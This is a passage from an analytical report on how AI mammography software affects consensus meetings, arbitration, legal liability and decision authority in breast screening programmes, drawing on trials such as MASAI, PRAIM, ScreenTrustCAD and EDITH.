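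The radiologists' choice of viewer further distorts the comparison, partly because of the consensus conference. Radiologists can easily display each other's annotations there only if they used the same software, so some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which were more likely to need discussion. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that 112.7 examinations per 1,000 went to consensus with AI and 111.1 without. Dividing their adjusted recall rates by these figures gives consensus recall rates of about 33% with AI and 34% without.

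The alerts are most similar to the lone AI flags in the other studies. Readers saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 (50%) were recalled, and 204 of those recalled had cancer, a PPV of 38%. The share recalled is far higher than for AI flags in Stockholm or Hungary, but a radiologist had already accepted each alert before the conference discussed it, and the threshold was much stricter. The paper states that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which assumes that the second radiologist had not independently flagged any of them.

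The reader rejected the other 1,156 alerts alone, and those examinations went to a conference only if the second reader had flagged them. In Stockholm, two radiologists would have discussed all of them. PRAIM thus moved much of the filtering of AI flags from the meeting to the individual reader, which saved meeting time. The researchers plan to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

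### Meetings when one radiologist reads alone

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading (The ASCO Post, *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*).

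In the AI arm, one radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they also turned on the AI's marks after a first look. They could recall a woman directly or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Because the readers had already seen the AI's output, the meeting was not a fresh judgement of it.

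Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they had worried before the trial about the number of consensus meetings, because readers might want to discuss the AI's marks or feel anxious about reading alone. There were 2,023 meetings (3.8% of examinations) with AI and 1,958 (3.7%) without, so the AI appears to have made no difference to the number.

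However, radiologists in the AI arm did only about half as many initial reads. There were about 35 meetings per 1,000 initial reads with AI and 19 without. A radiologist reading alone may have used the meeting partly as a substitute for the missing second reader. The comparison is imperfect because two radiologists who both want to refer the same woman in double reading generate only one meeting.

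Hernström and colleagues do not report how many meetings ended in recall. The 1,110 recalls in the AI arm include some women recalled without a meeting, so the 55% obtained by dividing recalls by the 2,023 meetings is not a consensus recall rate.

Radiologists in the trial often declined to follow the AI even when their instructions favoured recall. They were supposed to recall every woman with a score in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 had such a score. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer, and cleared the other 301. The figures do not separate women whom a reader cleared alone from those cleared at a meeting.

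Norway has planned a randomised trial with a similar division between single and double reading. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in mammographic screening in Norway* (Open Access Government, July 2024), a profile of the national programme, described the trial as about to start and listed the AI's effect on consensus among the open questions. Single reading produces no disagreements between readers, so the trial will change which cases go to consensus meetings even if the AI doesn't influence the people in them.

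Denmark has also introduced AI into screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* calls the results there encouraging and recommends that programmes continuously track recall, PPV and interval cancers. All three measures reflect both the initial readings and the consensus meetings, so a programme could track them and still miss a change in consensus decisions.

Reviews also tend to overlook the consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* attributes the varying effect of AI second readers on recall to arbitration rules and thresholds. Yet its table of study designs lists no consensus or arbitration for ScreenTrustCAD, even though a note to another table describes that trial's consensus meeting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools detection results from three prospective studies, including MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD,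 but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Pooling their consensus results would be even harder to justify, because examinations reach the meeting by a different route in each study.

### Why the meeting's own response stays hidden

Seeing the AI result first can change which examinations readers flag. The consensus meeting then discusses different cases, so its recall rate can change even if its members judge every finding as before. In the invented example below, the meeting recalls 20% of women with a faint finding and 70% of women with a strong one, with or without AI. With AI, the readers flag fewer faint findings and more strong ones.

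| | Faint findings discussed | Recalled | Strong findings discussed | Recalled | Consensus recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without AI | 60 | 12 | 40 | 28 | 40% |
| Readers with AI | 30 | 6 | 50 | 35 | 51% |

Someone who saw only the last column could wrongly conclude that AI had made the meeting more willing to recall. They could also miss a real change, because if the AI made the meeting stricter while the readers sent it stronger cases, the two effects could cancel out and leave the rate unchanged. The nearly identical rates in PRAIM are compatible with either this or no effect at all. In the Swedish reader experiment that included consensus, nearly all of the AI's effect occurred before the discussions, so the readers' influence is a serious possibility in live screening.

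Lång and colleagues mention that showing the AI's information only at the consensus meeting, unlike in their own design, could limit automation bias. The German third-reader study and ScreenTrustCAD both hid the AI's results until then, so the AI could not directly affect the first reads. But both showed the AI's result at every meeting, so neither has meetings without AI for comparison.

A programme could fill this gap by doing the first reads without AI, then randomly deciding for each flagged examination whether to show the AI's output at the consensus meeting. By a standard calculation, detecting a change in the consensus recall rate from 35% to 38% would take about 8,000 examinations. The 12 PRAIM sites discussed that many in three months. Detecting a change in the share of discussed examinations that lead to a cancer diagnosis, say from 5.3% to 5.8%, would take about 66,000 examinations,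 more than those sites discussed during the whole study.

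## Who makes the final decision and who answers for it

Programme rules determine who may decide whether to recall a woman, but that person may follow someone else's opinion, and another party may be liable if the decision is wrong. In the case of the 58-year-old woman, reader B thought the round mass was a cyst. If an AI flags the mass and the arbitrator agrees with B, the arbitrator has made the decision but followed B's opinion. If the mass proves to be cancer, the woman would probably claim compensation from the hospital.

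### English rules for arbitrators

The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes double reading mandatory and defines readers as people who interpret mammograms. Anyone who arbitrates alone or leads a panel should read at least 5,000 cases a year, work in the clinics where recalled women have further tests, and review interval cancers. The director of breast screening should approve each arbitrator and review their results every year. Under the NHS's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, the person who enters a result is the reader "directly responsible" for it.

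An AI cannot meet these conditions, but the rules have changed before. Until August 2016, only radiologists and breast clinicians could be the third reader or lead a consensus meeting, according to Hackney's doctoral thesis, *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units* (2021). Public Health England then opened both roles to suitably skilled radiographers. According to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), the change was meant to give services more flexibility and reduce delays caused by staff shortages.

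Current guidance states that an arbitrator's skills do not necessarily depend on their profession. Someone could therefore argue that an accurate AI should qualify as an arbitrator. Hackney also notes that nobody has specified how sensitive and specific a third reader must be, so no accuracy standard exists that would rule out an AI.

A radiographer who arbitrates sees what happens to recalled women and answers to a director for poor results. If software arbitrated instead, someone would have to choose its operating point, review the cancers it dismissed and repeat the checks after every update, and the rules would have to name that person.

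Hackney found no difference in average recall rates between English units with different arbitration procedures, or between units whose arbitrators came from different professions. This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who arbitrates, because unit averages can hide large differences between individuals, such as those Wharton and colleagues found in Guildford.

The NHS computer system already lets trainees enter their results, but it ignores them when it works out whether a case needs arbitration. A service could record an AI's opinions in the same way for a few months and count the extra arbitrations they would have caused.

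### What the AI may do in live screening

In the live studies from Sweden, Germany, Hungary and Scotland, the AI could send a woman's images for discussion or highlight part of them, but it could not recall her or dismiss a radiologist's flag. The table also includes EDITH, the British trial. The last column shows whether one person can return a woman to routine screening if the AI does not flag her images.

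| Programme or trial | What the AI can do | Who decides on disputed cases | Can one person clear a woman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Send an examination to consensus | Two radiologists | No |
| Third-reader study, Germany | Send an examination to consensus | The two original readers and a programme director | No |
| Routine service, Hungary | Prompt an extra review | An additional arbitrator | No |
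| MASAI, Sweden | Determine whether one or two radiologists read | The reader or a meeting of two radiologists | Yes |
| EDITH, United Kingdom | Replace the second reader, or determine how many people read | A human arbitrator or panel | Yes |

An AI that replaces one of two readers can affect the outcome without overruling anyone. If the AI and the remaining reader both miss a cancer that the replaced reader would have flagged, the case never reaches the human arbitrator.

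Rules also differ on whether a recall needs a consensus meeting. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* used data from a trial in Malmö that held consensus meetings before recalls. In MASAI, a radiologist could recall a woman directly.

If an AI replaced one reader in Norway, the programme would have to decide whether a high AI score carried the same veto as a high score from a human reader. The veto would mean that the AI could force a recall, because discussion cannot change its score, but withholding it would remove a protection that the second human reader now gives women.

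### European guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest using AI to support double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements. They suggest against replacing double reading with single reading supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and based on very low certainty evidence.

Neither recommendation specifies whether the people settling a disagreement should see the AI's result. The guideline group decided on the recommendations in July 2023, and they still stood in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Working groups* page. The PRAIM results and the main detection results of MASAI appeared in 2025. MASAI used single reading for most women, which is close to what the guidelines advise against, so the group now has much better evidence on that approach than in 2023. It has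 little new evidence on how AI affects consensus decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its result. Mammography software counts as high-risk if it needs independent approval as a medical device.

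Article 14 does not require a person to make every decision, so a hospital could argue that an AI arbitrator complies if a radiologist monitors its results and can reverse them. But a radiologist who never sees the cases the AI dismisses cannot in practice reverse those decisions. A panel that sees every case the AI flags can overrule it, although the experiments on automation bias show that the panel may still accept the AI's mistakes.

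The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not bind NHS screening services, but companies that sell the same software to the NHS and in the EU will have to comply with it in the EU.

### What EDITH's rules leave to people

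The EDITH trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three arrangements, according to its ISRCTN trial registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). On some days, two people read each mammogram as usual. On others, an AI replaces the second reader. On the rest, the AI assesses the mammograms first, then one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two people read those with a high likelihood. The readers in this third arrangement can see the AI's result.

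In every arrangement, a third expert or a panel settles disagreements. In the group where the AI reads first, a very high score always sends the images to arbitration. The AI can reopen a case that two people would have closed, but it cannot recall the woman. If "always" includes women whom both readers want to recall, the arbitrator could also cancel those recalls. The registry entry does not specify whether arbitrators will see the AI's score or marks.

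The entry also states that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection, and the EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives women the same assurance. However, if the AI finds a low likelihood of cancer and the only human reader agrees, just one person has decided that the woman needs no further tests. The assurance can therefore be true of decisions to recall, but not of every normal result. A woman reading the sheet could easily think it applies to every result, especially as the sheet does not mention arbitration.

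Women can opt out of having AI look at their images. Those who take part will not learn which group they were in.

The trial's targets leave arbitrators little room to recall women because of the AI. The researchers want to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Suppose the AI adds 50 disagreements per 1,000 women, about as many as it added at Centre 1 in the London study. If nothing else changed, arbitrators could recall only 4% of these women, and half of those recalled would need to have cancer. But replacing the second reader also removes some recalls, as it did at Centre 1, so the real limit should be less strict.

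Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028. The trial will measure arbitration rates and reader behaviour, including whether behaviour varies by AI product and threshold. A smaller study in Leeds focuses more directly on the arbitrator. According to ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits*, it examines how an additional independent read by the AI system Mia influences arbitration.

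### Sending the highest scores straight to recall

If an AI rates cancer as almost certain on an examination, a programme could recall the woman immediately, without a consensus meeting, even if the human readers disagree. This would save time and prevent a panel from dismissing a cancer that the software had detected.

MASAI provides the best case for recalling every woman with a top AI score. In the interim data, 490 women had scores in the top 1%, and 136 of them were found to have cancer. Recalling all 490 would have given a PPV of at least 28%, compared with about 21% in routine English screening.

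But radiologists had already recalled all 136. The rule would change the outcome only for the 301 whom radiologists had cleared, and nobody knows how many of them had cancer. The 28% figure combines the obvious cancers with these doubtful cases, so it cannot justify recalling the 301. Following them up would provide much better evidence.

A more cautious version would skip the panel discussion only when the human readers and the AI agree. In Stockholm, the panel discussed 484 examinations that both radiologists and the AI had flagged, and it recalled 400 of the women. Recalling all of them without discussion would have added 84 recalls but reduced discussions by 9%. This approach takes authority from the panel without letting the AI overrule a reader. Many centres already recall women without discussion when two human readers agree.

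### Dropping disagreements with low scores

A programme could also use a low AI score to settle a disagreement without a meeting. The argument for this is mostly about workload, since a service that struggles to staff its meetings could spend the time on cases more likely to be cancer. In Stockholm, one radiologist alone had flagged 1,858 of the 5,489 discussed examinations (34%). Dropping them would have avoided 254 false recalls but missed nine cancers.

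This proposal gives the AI more power than direct recall after agreement does, because it lets software dismiss a finding that a qualified person considers suspicious. If the finding is cancer, nobody looks at it again in that screening round. Under this rule, the 65-year-old German woman whose aggressive cancer had a very low AI score would have returned to routine screening.

Readers might also change their behaviour if they expected software to remove weak flags. They might flag more freely, as readers seem to have done at the London centre where a panel checked every flag, and the old data would then no longer predict the rule's effects. Or they might stop flagging faint findings that they expected the software to dismiss.

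Letting the reader who raised a flag insist on a meeting would reduce the risk, much as Norway's veto does. The AI would then remove only flags that the reader chose not to defend. This would save fewer meetings than automatic dismissal, and a reader who trusts the AI too much might give up a correct flag. But a named person would be responsible for each dismissal, so this seems a better first step.

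### Letting AI clear women whom nobody reads

Some proposals avoid disagreements by removing the human readers from some examinations. Ridley reported in *Radiologists and AI* that the AI company Vara and its partners tested such a system on data from eight German screening sites. The software reports examinations that are very likely to be normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. The AI could have classified 63% of examinations in one test set as normal. The combined system had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for an average radiologist without AI.

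The researchers argue that this preserves the radiologists' final oversight while letting screening programmes automate more decisions gradually. But radiologists would oversee only the examinations that reached them, and the AI would make the final decision on the other 63%. The test also compared the system with a single average radiologist rather than with two readers and a consensus meeting, so it does not show what German screening would gain or lose.

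In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?*, Katalinic considers a smaller step justifiable, which is to give up human double reading when using AI. He cites PRAIM and MASAI, whose detection results partly support him, although every examination in PRAIM still had two human readers and MASAI kept two for the highest AI scores. A programme that gave up double reading would hold fewer meetings about disagreements between human readers, but a reader working alone may ask for more meetings, as seems to have happened in MASAI.

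### Who is liable when a panel overrules the AI

In the NHS, the hospital trust usually pays compensation for its staff's negligence. A manufacturer may also be liable if its software is defective, but a hospital would find it harder to blame the manufacturer after using the product for an unintended purpose. Under its approved US description, for example, Transpara is an aid to physicians, who are warned not to base decisions about patients on its analysis alone. European approvals can allow other uses, so a service would need to check the terms for its own product and version before using it as an arbitrator.

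When a panel dismisses an AI's flag, the record may also contain a box around the place where a tumour later appeared, whereas dismissing a colleague's flag leaves a record of two professionals disagreeing. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in 48 of the women whom the reader pairs decided not to recall. In live screening, each of those marks could become evidence in a claim.

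An American experiment suggests that lay people would take an AI's findings seriously when judging a radiologist. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had detected the abnormality than when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist gained little clear protection. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

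If arbitrators expect such judgements, they have a reason to recall every woman the AI flags. An unnecessary recall causes anxiety and further tests but rarely a lawsuit, while a missed cancer may cause serious harm and a large claim. A panel could therefore recall a woman to protect itself even if its members think she is healthy. Disagreeing with the AI increases a panel's legal risk more than agreeing with it reduces that risk, so fear of liability would probably add more recalls than it prevented.

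The experiment differs from arbitration because its radiologist worked alone, while an arbitrator may have one or two negative human opinions on record. Jurors might find those opinions reassuring, or they might judge the arbitrator more harshly for deliberately rejecting a warning. English judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury, and the Nordic countries compensate many injured patients without requiring proof of fault, so the pressure should be weaker there than in the United States.

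Screening programmes also discourage excessive recall. English services compare each reader's recall rate with the national average, so a panel that recalled women defensively would soon stand out. In Stockholm and Hungary, recall rates were low for cases flagged only by AI, which gives no sign of defensive recall. The German panel's rate was higher, but the study does not show whether liability played any part.

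A programme could protect careful arbitrators by recording why they dismissed an AI flag and how often such flags lead to a cancer diagnosis. In Stockholm, only about 1% of flags raised by AI alone led to one. Without these records, a court that sees only the AI's box around one missed tumour could easily overestimate how strong a warning it was.

### What screening staff and women want

British screening staff seem to want AI to read mammograms but not to make the final decision. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022) surveyed accredited UK readers for *AI in breast screening mammography*. The readers approved of AI replacing one of the two initial readers but objected to it replacing all of them. For the option they approved, the questionnaire specified that a different specialist would make the final decision if the AI and the remaining reader disagreed. They also wanted the AI to show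 where it suspected cancer.

The survey took place in May 2020, before any of the live studies. Readers who have since spent months reviewing an AI's false alarms might view it less favourably, or they might have learned to trust it.

Another British project studied arbitration itself by surveying 49 screening units and conducting 21 staff interviews. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, report its themes and recommendations but not how many staff held each view. They propose hiding the original readers' identities from arbitrators, choosing arbitrators based on their performance data, and possibly moving arbitration to a central NHS service. They also call for more research on how people and AI can best decide together.

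Concealing the source of each reading could stop an arbitrator from deferring to a senior colleague or dismissing a flag just because it came from software. A service could do this by displaying human and AI marks in the same style, as the Strasbourg researchers did. But concealment might also make decisions less accurate, because the source can be useful information. For example, an arbitrator who knows that the AI was not given the earlier mammograms can check whether they explain its flag.

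Central arbitration has a clearer advantage. Each arbitrator would handle more disputes, so the NHS could measure individual performance more reliably, including how often an arbitrator wrongly dismissed an AI's flag. But it would be harder to keep the discussion between the original readers, which some programmes value.

Women's views are less specific. Most women in a Scottish survey supported AI as a decision aid or in combination with specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Most women support AI use in breast screening, U.K. survey finds*. In an American survey of more than 500 women at one institution, most preferred AI to assist radiologists and few were comfortable with it working independently, according to EMJ's *Majority Support AI-Assisted Mammograms, But Few Trust It Alone*.

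These answers are about reading mammograms in general and give little guidance on arbitration. A woman may want a person to make the final decision and still want further tests if an AI flags something that two radiologists consider harmless. Researchers could ask how many unnecessary recalls women would accept to find one more cancer, and whether they would want to know that a panel had overruled an AI's flag on their own images.
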